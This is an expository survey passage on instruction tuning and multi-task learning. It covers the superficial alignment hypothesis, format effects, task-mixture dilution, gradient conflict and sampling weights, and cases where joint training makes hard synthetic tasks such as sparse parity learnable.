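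The model trained only on poems could explain in prose how US states got their names, but the chess model answered almost everything with a chess game. Of the three rules, one steadily raises the probability of ending the response, one discourages repetition, and one changes the probabilities of 15 fixed words. None of them depends on the request, so the link between request and response must come from the pre-trained model.

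Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The untuned Llama-2 did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned one 77.4%. The untuned model could already match responses to instructions, but it gave a higher probability to text that was not a response.

Llama-2's pre-training data may have included instructions with answers, so the researchers repeated the experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Training on responses alone gave a similar win rate of 43.7%.

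These results change how to read the curves for the number of training tasks. The first few tasks in a mixture may bring a large gain that has little to do with what those tasks are, because almost any task will get the model to respond. Gains from tasks added later are better evidence that the variety of tasks matters.

### Style and correctness

LIMA's crowdworkers and Hewitt's language-model judge both rated whole responses, and a well-presented response can be wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of new GSM8K problems correctly, and the GSM8K version answered 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K version's in 0.24%. The win rates in the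 previous experiments may therefore be a poor measure of correctness.

In their error analysis, formatting errors nearly stopped falling after about 100 examples of a task, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 problems. This result comes from adding examples of a single training task, not new tasks, but it shows that fine-tuning can improve more than style.

The form of an answer can affect whether it is right, so the two are hard to separate completely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a step-by-step layout as style but finds that it leads models to correct answers more consistently. Even an opening such as "To find" can change how the rest of the answer proceeds.

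Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the distinction with a measurement. They ask how much information one must add to a model with parameters $\theta$ to reach a score $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ with } \theta \ge \delta\}.$$

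$P$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training examples or extra parameters it contains. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper bounds on it.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the pre-trained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. So little information can't contain a method for solving mathematics problems, so the ability must have come from pre-training. Reaching the best possible score took far more. For Olmo3-7B, it took about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, the test of constraints such as word limits. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. (That training included data for both tests, which may explain part of the change.)

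This largely reconciles LIMA with Raghavendra and colleagues. A little tuning can bring out much of a model's existing ability, but the last part of the improvement takes much more tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter model, where a little fine-tuning on form alone was enough to teach the form, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

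### Recent tests of format and wording

Output format still distorts measurements of recent models. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked for the same answers in four formats, including plain text and JSON, a notation for structured data. Changing only the format moved an untuned model's accuracy by 22.5 points on average over six tasks, and by up to 70 points on one of them. In some cases, training on a task in one format raised accuracy by more than 40 points in that format and hardly at all in the others. Testing in a single format may therefore greatly overstate what a model has learned about the task, or miss it entirely.

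Damaging the wording of instructions gives a less clear result. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned models on about 123,000 examples, some 56,000 of them from Super-NaturalInstructions, after deleting, shuffling, replacing or misspelling words in the instructions. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 74.3 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, whether all its training instructions were damaged or all were clean. But it had also scored 74.3 before any tuning, so this benchmark could hardly have shown a difference. Damaging the instructions at test time, however, lowered the score of the model trained on clean instructions from 74.3 to 68.9 on MMLU, and from 66.8 to 50.6 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

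Tests with new constraints offer the best evidence that models use the wording of instructions. For example, a prompt may require the answer to contain two statements for every question. It gives no list of allowed answers to guess from, and an ordinary, well-formed answer will usually break the rule. A model can follow the rule reliably only if it uses the words of the request or has trained on the same constraint. Guessing or a general answer format therefore can't easily explain the high scores that leading models now reach on IFBench, the test by Pyatkin and colleagues, even if some of the models trained on its constraints.

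A model can meet such a constraint without learning a new task from its description, and many of the constraints are about form. The partial constraints in *LIFT* demand more, because a model must also work out where each one applies. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models struggle even with the simpler directive to answer the same multiple-choice questions with a letter, a number or a Roman numeral.

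## What a larger mixture does to the tasks inside it

A model can learn a held-in task from that task's own examples. Training on the other tasks in the mixture may help the model learn it, or may take up training time and parameters that the held-in task needs. In instruction tuning, as the mixture grows, scores on held-in tasks tend to rise at first and then fall, while scores on new tasks keep rising.

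### Where held-in scores peak

*The Flan Collection* shows this most directly. It fine-tuned T5 models of five sizes, from about 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on random sets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks and on the full collection. Every set included the same eight held-in tasks, four of question answering and four of entailment, so the smallest set seems to have contained only those eight.

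Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though the larger models peaked later and declined less. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores on MMLU, the held-out test of knowledge, by a roughly constant amount. Four of the five models had their best MMLU scores with every task included, while the smallest peaked earlier.

The paper gives the size of the full collection as 1,873 tasks in its list of runs but 1,836 in its results, and does not explain the difference. The 2% gap is too small to change the shape of either curve.

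The rise up to 200 tasks means training on about 190 other tasks helped the eight held-in ones. The later fall could come from conflicting gradients, limited model capacity or too few updates per task, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. *The Flan Collection* suggests the largest models could benefit from thousands more tasks, on both held-in and held-out tests. The held-out curves support this better than the held-in curves, which had already passed their peak.

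### Conflicting gradients

Suppose a model has two parameters, and at some point in training the gradients of tasks A and B are

$$g_A = (4, 1), \qquad g_B = (-1, 1).$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so task A needs the first parameter to decrease and task B needs it to increase. Both need the second to decrease. If the tasks have equal shares of the mixture, the model follows the average gradient, $d = (1.5, 1)$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the loss on task $k$ changes by about $-\eta \, g_k \cdot d$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the changes are

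$$\text{A: } -0.1\,(4 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1) = -0.7, \qquad \text{B: } -0.1\,(-1 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1) = +0.05.$$

The model gets worse at task B even though half the training is on B, because A's gradient is longer and dominates the average. The two gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative (here, −3).

Changing the weights can fix this particular step. With weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, the combined gradient is $(0, 1)$, and both losses fall by 0.1. The new weights give a better result for B but make A improve much more slowly.

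The way examples are grouped also matters. *Muppet* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) trained RoBERTa, a model that classifies text rather than writing it, on 35 datasets in three ways: one dataset after another, in single-dataset batches taken in random order, and with the gradients of several datasets averaged at every step. After fine-tuning on five test datasets, the model trained with averaged gradients did best by a clear margin. A step based on one dataset can undo progress on another, whereas an average at least takes both into account.

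### Limited capacity

Some conflicts between tasks persist throughout training because the model is too small to do both well. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and the loss is $(w-1)^2$ on task A and $(w-5)^2$ on task B. Training equally on both leads to $w = 3$ and a loss of 4 on each. Weighting the tasks unequally moves $w$ closer to 1 or 5, which helps one task and harms the other, but no weighting brings both losses to zero. A second parameter that affected only task B would solve the problem.

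The Pareto front is the set of results where neither task can improve without the other getting worse. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, traced this front for translation from English into French and Chinese, which they chose because they expected strong interference. They varied the share of French in the training data from 10% to 90% and measured the loss on each language. Then they made the model two, three and four times as deep, increasing it from 120 to 187 million parameters. The larger models improved the whole front, so they did better whatever the relative importance of the two languages.

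This doesn't show how much of the original loss came from competition between the languages, since a larger model would probably also translate into a single language better. The Flan result that larger models lose less on held-in tasks is similarly ambiguous, because larger models have more room for many tasks but may also need fewer examples of each.

### Fewer updates per task

Interference can also be a matter of arithmetic. If training has $S$ steps of $B$ examples each, a task with share $w_k$ of the mixture contributes

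$$n_k = w_k \, S \, B$$

examples. With a fixed number of steps, adding tasks reduces $n_k$ for those already there. This is dilution, and it can lower a task's score even when the other tasks are harmless. If the Flan experiment had sampled all tasks equally, the eight held-in tasks would have made up 4% of a 200-task mixture but only 0.4% of the full collection.

In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that separates dilution from the other causes. They sorted 24 datasets into eight families, such as summarisation and reading comprehension, and fine-tuned T5 on every pair of families for 200,000 steps, with half the examples from each. They also trained T5 on each family alone and recorded its score on that family after 100,000 steps, when it had seen as many of the family's examples as in joint training, and after 200,000 steps, when it had received the same total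 amount of training.

Each pair gives two results, one for each family, for a total of 56. By their count, joint training did worse than training on the tested family alone in 21 of the 56 when both models saw the same number of examples from that family, and in 38 when the total amount of training was equal. In the 17 cases that make up the difference, the partner family did no harm by itself, but the steps used on it would have been better used on the tested family.

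| Family tested | Alone, 100,000 steps | Alone, 200,000 steps | With summarisation | With commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 14.7 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 16.5 |
| Entailment | 64.9 | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.9 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 66.0 |
| Semantic parsing | 72.1 | 72.8 | 78.3 | 76.3 |

On questions answered from memory, adding commonsense data raised the score from 14.7 to 16.5 with the same number of question examples. Adding more question examples instead would have raised it to 20.0, which clearly shows dilution. Adding summarisation data was harmful, because it nearly halved the score with the same number of question examples.

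By contrast, semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal query) did better when trained with any of the seven partner families than when trained alone, even if training alone included twice as much training on parsing examples. Doubling the parsing training added only 0.7 points, while adding summarisation data instead added 6.2. A task that gains little from more training on its own examples loses almost nothing when other tasks take some of its share of the mixture.

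*The Flan Collection* also removed one source of tasks at a time from an equally weighted mixture. The held-in score was 64.9 with every source included.

| Source left out | Held-in score |
|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | 55.3 |
| T0's other datasets | 63.2 |
| Dialogue | 65.4 |
| Worked reasoning | 65.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 65.9 |
| Program synthesis | 66.9 |

Removing any of the last four sources slightly raised the score. The increases could come from less dilution, since the remaining sources then made up a larger share of the mixture, or from less conflict. The score probably fell so much without Flan 2021 because that source includes most of the held-in tasks.

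### Choosing each task's share

Developers can limit dilution by choosing the shares carefully. Sampling in proportion to dataset size neglects small datasets, while equal sampling repeats them so often that the model memorises them. Raffel and colleagues tried two compromises on T5. The simpler one is a cap like FLAN's: if dataset $m$ has $e_m$ examples, the sampling rule treats it as having no more than $K$,

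$$r_m = \frac{\min(e_m, K)}{\sum_n \min(e_n, K)}.$$

The other is temperature sampling, which raises each share to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_m = \frac{r_m^{1/T}}{\sum_n r_n^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes, and as $T$ grows the shares become more equal.

Suppose a mixture has three datasets, with 4,000,000, 90,000 and 2,500 examples. A cap of 250,000 reduces only the first. With $T = 2$, each dataset's share is then proportional to the square root of its capped size. The square roots are 500, 300 and 50, and dividing them by their sum, 850, gives the shares in the third row below. The last column shows how many times the model would see each example of the smallest dataset in a million draws.

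| Method | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Passes through the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 97.7% | 2.2% | 0.06% | 0.2 |
| Cap of 250,000 | 73.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 2.9 |
| Cap of 250,000 and $T = 2$ | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% | 23.5 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 133 |

Raffel and colleagues compared these methods with separate fine-tuning, using a T5 model with 220 million parameters. The table shows four of their tests. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, SQuAD is a set of questions about passages, and the last column is a translation score.

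| Training | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 39.8 |
| Joint, equal shares | 76.1 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 34.3 |
| Joint, cap of about 260,000 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 67.9 | 35.2 |
| Joint, cap of about 1 million | 80.8 | 80.4 | 67.4 | 36.9 |
| Joint, cap of about 2 million and $T = 2$ | 81.9 | 79.4 | 69.9 | 36.7 |

Equal shares did worst on all four tests. The best cap depended on the task. GLUE did best with a cap of about 260,000, while French, which has a very large dataset, kept improving as the cap rose. A temperature of 2 gave reasonable results throughout.

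Joint training did worse than separate fine-tuning on most tasks, even though Raffel and colleagues chose a different saved version of the joint model for each test. A likely reason is that the joint models trained less on each task. After pre-training, each separate model had about 260,000 steps of fine-tuning on its own task or benchmark. The joint models trained for about 786,000 steps, the same total as pre-training and fine-tuning combined, but divided them among all the tasks and the unlabelled text.

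A task's weight in a mixture depends on the scale of its loss as well as its sampling share. A model that guesses between two labels has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while one that guesses among 50,000 word pieces has a loss of $\log 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. Without an adjustment, the second task can dominate the gradient. Aghajanyan and colleagues divided each loss by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible outputs, so that guessing has a loss of 1 on every task. They kept the datasets' natural proportions because changing the sampling rates had led to overfitting and unstable training in their early experiments. This finding conflicts with the T5 results, perhaps partly because Aghajanyan and colleagues' model had separate output layers for many tasks.

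For instruction tuning, *The Flan Collection* chose the weights of its training sources by leaving out sources, ranking them by their effect on MMLU, and then relying on the researchers' judgement. Removing this weighting lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on held-in tasks, without solved examples, from 73.8 to 71.2, and its MMLU score from 50.3 to 45.4. The drop was larger on MMLU, the held-out test, perhaps because the researchers had used it to set the weights.

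### Correcting gradients instead of weighting tasks

Fixed weights don't change when conflicts arise, so several methods compute a separate gradient for each task at every step and adjust these gradients before combining them. One such method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that directly opposes another. In the example above, this changes $g_A$ from $(4, 1)$ to $(2.5, 2.5)$ and $g_B$ from $(-1, 1)$ to about $(-0.29, 1.18)$. Their average is $(1.10, 1.84)$. A step of size 0.1 along it lowers A's loss by about 0.62 and B's by about 0.07.

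But the corrected direction is still a weighted sum of the original gradients. Here it equals

$$0.59\,g_A + 1.25\,g_B,$$

which is the direction that fixed weights of 32% and 68% would give, with a larger step. A correction method can therefore do something new only if its effective weights change usefully during training.

In translation experiments by Xin and colleagues, PCGrad and four other multi-task optimization methods gave results on the same trade-off front as fixed task weights, and never beyond it. In most of the runs they examined, the effective weights hardly changed. Computing a gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at about the same slower speed and had lower losses.

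They also suggest why earlier papers reported gains. When they simulated the common practice of trying only three learning rates (the size of each training step), the choice of the three changed the results six to seven times as much as random variation between runs. An old method with a poorly chosen learning rate can easily look worse than a new one. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion in supervised and reinforcement learning. Adding up the task losses, with standard techniques against overfitting, matched or beat the more complicated methods.

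Gama and Grassi (2025) argue in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* that these tests were too easy. They compared newer methods against equal weighting on harder problems in computer vision and chemistry. The table shows the average change relative to training a separate model for each task, so a negative number means joint training did worse.

| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best correction method |
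|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit and redraw another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Three kinds of labels for street scenes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

The best methods clearly beat equal weights, but fixed weights came close to them on all three problems. Trying every combination of fixed weights was impractical, so Gama and Grassi first had to complete a run of a correction method and take the weights from it. Fixed weights could also be unstable on the molecule problem, where results at one setting ranged from about −50% to −95%.

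They attribute the pattern to conflict between tasks, which they measure as the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. A value of 1 means all the gradients point the same way. The average was about 0.7 on the easiest problems, 0.45 on the street scenes with three tasks, and 0.3 on the molecules. But this measure depends heavily on the number of tasks. If $n$ gradients have equal length and are perpendicular, so that they neither help nor oppose one another, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for eleven. The low value for molecules may therefore be weak evidence of conflict.

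None of these problems resembles a mixture of hundreds of language tasks. For language, the evidence here favours good fixed task weights, and a larger model if there is computing power to spare. But that evidence comes from pairs of translation tasks, where researchers can try many weights, which isn't possible with 1,800 tasks.

### Fine-tuning on one task after joint training

A developer who cares about one task can train on a mixture first and then fine-tune on that task alone, which recovers most of the performance lost in joint training. When Raffel and colleagues did this with T5, the French score rose from 36.3 after joint training to 39.8, the same as with separate fine-tuning. The GLUE score rose from 81.4 to 83.1, compared with 83.3 with separate fine-tuning. Training on the mixture first therefore had little benefit and did no lasting harm.

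Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the benefit of joint training depends on the number of datasets. They trained seven copies of RoBERTa on mixtures ranging from 10 datasets to their full collection of about 50, then fine-tuned each copy on five datasets that were in every mixture. With fewer than about 15 datasets, joint training generally left the model worse than one fine-tuned without it. Past a turning point of 10 to 25 datasets, depending on the test, results improved as datasets were added. The exception was RTE, a small entailment dataset, which gained from the start and rose from 78.7% to 87.8% accuracy with the full mixture. Small datasets generally gained most, as one would expect if the mixture makes up for a lack of examples.

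Even a large mixture didn't help every model. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained BART on the same collection, and its HellaSwag score fell from 84.1 to 75.9, although HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, was in the mixture. The larger RoBERTa model gained three points on the same test.

Aribandi and colleagues instead mixed tasks into T5's pre-training, alongside ordinary text, and then fine-tuned the model on SuperGLUE. With batches of 512 examples, scores generally rose as the mixture grew from 30 randomly chosen tasks to 55, 80 and then all 107. With batches of 128 the trend was weaker, perhaps because a small batch contains only a few of the tasks and so gives a poor estimate of the average gradient. Their smallest set was above the turning point that Aghajanyan and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible.

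They also tried to pick the best tasks, using the average benefit that each family had brought to the others in the paired experiment.

| Tasks mixed into pre-training | SuperGLUE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| 48 chosen tasks | 76.4 |
| 55 random tasks | 77.0 |
| All 107 | 79.9 |

The chosen tasks did no better than a random selection of similar size. The paired results, which came from fine-tuning, evidently didn't predict which tasks would help in pre-training. The advantage of the full set is harder to interpret, because that set included SuperGLUE's own tasks, which a smaller set may have lacked.

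Instruction tuning gives a similar head start. *The Flan Collection* reports that when fine-tuned on a single task, its instruction-tuned model, Flan-T5, learned faster and reached higher accuracy than an ordinary T5. On some tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 did better without fine-tuning than T5 did with it.

In *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023) measured how much data this saves. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct on the 119 English test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, so these became held-in tasks. They compared it with a T5 of the same size that had no instruction tuning and was trained without instructions in its input. The scores are ROUGE-L.

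| Starting model | Examples per task | 119 separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Up to 1,000 | 68.9 | 68.1 |
| T5 | All | 71.0 | Not reported |
| Tk-Instruct | Up to 200 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| Tk-Instruct | Up to 1,000 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | All | 72.0 | 74.7 |

The separate T5 models trained on all the data scored 71.0, which Gupta and colleagues treat as the previous best result. Tk-Instruct nearly matched it with 200 examples per task, or 6% of the data, and passed it with 25%. Part of this advantage comes from the instructions, not just from training on more tasks. When Gupta and colleagues trained T5 on Tk-Instruct's 757 training tasks without instructions and then on 6% of the new data, the joint model reached only 65.6.

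Joint training also beat separate training at every amount of data when the starting model was Tk-Instruct, but it was slightly worse when the starting model was plain T5. The Tk-Instruct result differs from the T5 results of Raffel and colleagues, possibly because of the training budget. Gupta and colleagues list two passes through the data as their setting, so the joint model had as much practice on each task as the separate models did. Any help from related tasks (24 of the 119 are entailment tasks) could therefore show up in the scores.

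Gupta and colleagues report that two categories got worse in the joint setting, question rewriting by 12 points and title writing by 23. These figures appear to be a mistake, because the summary table behind them has some scores under the wrong headings and the paper's full results show much smaller differences. Question rewriting scored 67.6 after instruction tuning, against 67.9 for the best comparison model. Title writing scored 44.0 at best, against 45.2, although it dropped to 38.2 when the model trained on all the data.

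The losses are clearer among the separate models. Starting from Tk-Instruct instead of T5 lowered the best score on title writing from 48.4 to 44.6, and on judging whether a passage answers a question from 80.4 to 75.2. It raised the best score on resolving ambiguous references from 74.4 to 82.8. Instruction tuning can therefore improve the average score but make a model a worse starting point for some tasks, even when developers later fine-tune it on all of a task's data.

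## Tasks that fail alone and succeed in joint training

Some tasks that a network fails to learn alone become learnable in joint training. The two most detailed studies of this effect train small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so they don't show directly what happens when developers fine-tune a pre-trained language model. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, kept the size of the network fixed and measured how many training steps it needed. Both, Hoover and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models, Smarter Learning*, measured how large a network had to be. (Both is the first author's surname.)

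### Six tasks with hidden rules

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a training sequence has 120 pairs, each with an input $x$ of ten numbers and an answer $f(x)$. A program draws a new rule $f$ for every sequence, and the network must predict each answer from the pairs before it. This is in-context learning, as in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but without a fixed list of training rules.

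| Task | Rule behind each sequence |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Multiply the ten inputs by ten hidden weights and add the results |
| Sparse linear regression | The same, but with only three of the weights in use |
| LeakyReLU regression | The same as linear regression, but halve the answer if it is negative |
| Quadratic regression | Multiply inputs together in pairs, weight the products and add them |
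| Sparse parity on two bits | Multiply two hidden inputs, each of which is 1 or −1 |
| Sparse parity on three bits | Multiply three hidden inputs, each of which is 1 or −1 |

The last two are parity tasks because the product is −1 whenever an odd number of the chosen inputs are −1. There are only 45 ways to choose two inputs out of ten, and each example in the sequence rules out about half of the wrong choices. A program that checked all 45 would usually find the right one after a dozen examples, but such a method is hard to learn by gradient descent.

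The network was a 12-layer transformer. Each training step used 64 sequences, with $64/k$ from each of the $k$ tasks in the mixture, so a step of joint training used the same amount of data as a step of single-task training.

The tasks' losses have different scales, so Kim and colleagues divided each loss by the loss of the best possible answer that ignores the earlier pairs. The result stays close to 1 during a plateau. They counted a task as past its plateau once its training loss, averaged over the previous 100 steps, fell below 0.8. They counted it as learned when the average test error fell below 0.2 or, for parity, when accuracy passed 95%.

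They trained networks on every combination of the six tasks, three times each. The table shows how many thousands of steps each task took to leave its plateau, averaged over all combinations of a given size that included it.

| Tasks trained together | Parity, two bits | Parity, three bits | Linear | Quadratic | LeakyReLU | Sparse linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | 35.6 | 17.1 | 9.7 | 33.8 |
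| 2 | 26.5 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

When the network trained only on two-bit parity, it was still on the plateau after a million steps, or 64 million sequences. With one other task in the mixture, it left the plateau after 26,500 steps on average, and with all six tasks, after 2,300. The network could learn the regression tasks alone, but it also left the plateau much sooner on those when it trained on several tasks together. Most of the improvement came from the first two partner tasks.

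Once a task left its plateau, the network usually learned it soon after. In joint training on all six tasks, the network learned the slowest, three-bit parity, in about 5,000 steps. In separate runs, it took about 111,000 steps in total to learn the four regression tasks and never learned either parity task.

The saving is larger still when measured in a task's own examples. Linear regression alone took 35,600 steps, with 64 of its own sequences in each. With six tasks it took 1,900 steps and had only a sixth of each batch:

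$$35{,}600 \times 64 \approx 2.3 \text{ million}, \qquad 1{,}900 \times \frac{64}{6} \approx 20{,}000.$$

Linear regression thus needed about a hundredth as many of its own sequences in joint training as it did alone. If the other tasks had only diluted the training data, it would have needed the same number of its own sequences and six times as many steps.

The benefit of the partner tasks must come from the way training proceeds, not from missing information they supply about a rule. Each sequence here has its own hidden rule, so a linear regression sequence contains no information about which two bits matter in a parity sequence, whereas in Caruana's example with "$A$ or $F$", labels for one task revealed the feature $F$ that the other task needed. Parity data wasn't scarce either, because the program could generate as much as the network needed. Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit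 to structure that the tasks share, and *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* derives a similar speed-up for simplified tasks with both shared and separate parts.

### How far the speed-up holds

The time a task takes alone varies a great deal within the paper. Kim and colleagues report single-task times for the same three regression tasks in three places:

| Experiment | Linear | Sparse linear | Quadratic |
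|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 35,600 steps | 33,800 | 17,100 |
| Networks saved for a later test | 19,000 | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| Comparison with an uneven mixture | 2,800 | 2,300 | 10,200 |

For linear regression, joint training was about 19 times faster in the main comparison but only 1.4 times faster in the uneven mixture, where it took 2,000 steps. The paper doesn't explain this difference, so the exact speed-up for regression is uncertain. The parity result is more certain because none of the reported single-task runs left the plateau.

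The uneven mixture gave one of five tasks half of the training and the other four an eighth each. Two-bit parity escaped after 2,400 steps and three-bit parity after 3,000, about the same as with equal shares. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a careful balance between tasks.

The effect doesn't depend on transformers either. Kim and colleagues trained Mamba and Hyena, which process sequences without a transformer's attention mechanism, on some of the same task pairs. Adding linear regression shortened the plateau for quadratic regression and for two-bit parity, and adding quadratic regression shortened it for three-bit parity.

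Another check used real words, but again with a network trained from scratch. In WordSelection(4), each example is a list of four words, and the answer is one of them. The network sees five solved examples and a new list, and must work out which position holds the answer. If the answer is the second word in all five examples, it should pick the second word of the new list. When trained on this task alone, the network stayed on a plateau for more than 180,000 steps. Mixing in a version with two words instead of four cut this to 3,200. Mixing in WordLength, a task about the total number of letters in four words, also shortened the plateau.

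But training on two tasks together does not always speed up both. In Regbench, a randomly generated machine with a few internal states produces strings of symbols, and the network must infer the machine's rules from the strings. Training on Regbench and quadratic regression together shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but did not change the one for Regbench. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the speed-up as a general tendency and not a universal law.

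The paper lists a single learning rate, 0.0001, for its experiments, so the failures in single-task training may depend on the training settings. Xin and colleagues' work on translation showed how much an unsuitable learning rate can distort a comparison. Joint training solved the problem with these settings, but a different rate or training method might let a network learn two-bit parity by itself.

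### Adding tasks gradually

Kim and colleagues mixed all the tasks from the first step. An earlier study found that this was not the best schedule. Bhasin, Ossowski and colleagues (2024), in *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?*, also trained transformers from scratch to infer hidden functions from examples. Each function first computes a weighted sum $t$ of the inputs and then applies a linear, quadratic or cubic formula to it. The quadratic formula, for instance, is

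$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(t + \frac{t^2 - 1}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

They compared three schedules of equal length. The first used linear, then quadratic, then cubic functions, dropping each before starting the next. The second sampled all three at random throughout. The third, which they call a mixed curriculum, began with linear functions, added quadratic ones after a third of the training and cubic ones after two thirds, and kept the earlier functions in the mixture.

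Only the mixed curriculum led to accurate answers on quadratic functions. Random mixing did worse, and training on one kind of function after another did worst, probably because the network forgot the earlier kinds. Three of five networks trained with the mixed curriculum converged, while none of the five trained only on quadratic functions did.

Joint training also required fewer examples of cubic functions. They appeared only in the last third of training, where they made up a third of the data, or a ninth of the total. The jointly trained network still had a lower error on cubic functions during training than one trained only on them, and a comparable error in the final test.

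The poor result from random mixing seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that mixing tasks from the start improved performance. But the tasks are different, and a network could learn their quadratic task without joint training. Three kinds of function may also be too few, or too similar, to produce the full effect.

*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes a clearer case of joint training failing where a gradual schedule works. It trains transformers on number sequences generated by recurrence rules, which compute each number from earlier ones. With two rules and 10% of the input hidden at random, transformers trained jointly failed to generalise to both rules within 1,200 passes through the data. They succeeded when the rules were added one by one, or when they learned both rules before any input was hidden. Networks trained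 on all the rules from the start could handle at most four, even when they had six layers or were very wide.

### Learning addition with a smaller network

Both and colleagues studied ListOps, a collection of nested sums in which one operation can contain another. An example with modulus 10, where only the remainder after division by 10 counts, is

$$\text{ADD}(9, \text{ADD}(3, 4)) \rightarrow \text{ADD}(9, 7) \rightarrow 6.$$

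The network learns to write out the intermediate step as well as the answer. Without such steps, even models with more than 10 million parameters failed to learn nested sums.

The operations are maximum (MAX), minimum (MIN), median (MED), addition (ADD), multiplication (PROD), and alternating addition and subtraction (NADD). The input names the operation, so the network doesn't have to infer a rule from examples. But each number is a separate symbol, and nothing in the symbols shows that 7 is greater than 6 or that 8 is even. The network has to learn such properties from the problems it trains on.

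To ensure the test sums were new, Both and colleagues set aside 100 of the 1,000 possible three-digit sequences. No training sum contained any of these sequences, and every test sum contained at least one.

They trained networks of many sizes on each operation and on various mixtures. Each network was a small transformer block applied four times in a row, and widening the block increased the number of parameters. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy against size, and used the size at which the curve reached 80% of its maximum as their estimate of the smallest network that can learn the task.

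MAX and MIN needed the smallest networks. ADD, NADD and PROD with a prime modulus needed about ten times as many parameters. With modulus 20, training on ADD and PROD together reduced the network size needed for ADD by a factor of 2.5. Over a range of non-prime moduli, the reduction averaged a factor of 3.6 but varied considerably.

A network that was too small to learn addition alone learned both addition and multiplication when trained on them together. This goes against the idea that every extra task uses up part of a network's capacity.

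### Which partner tasks help

Joint training helped only with some partner tasks. In the table, a ratio of 2 means joint training halved the network size needed, and a ratio below 1 means it required a larger network. The figures are averages over several moduli, with standard deviations.

| Tasks trained together | Modulus | Size needed alone divided by size needed jointly |
|---|---|---|
| ADD with PROD | Not prime | 3.6 ± 1.6 |
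| ADD with PROD | Prime | 0.85 ± 0.25 |
| PROD with MAX | Prime moduli included | 3.3 ± 1.3 |
| PROD with MAX and ADD | Prime | 0.77 ± 0.13 |

A more varied mixture of tasks is not always better. Joint training with MAX made PROD with a prime modulus easier to learn, but adding the ADD task removed this benefit. The network then had to be about 1.3 times as large as for PROD alone.

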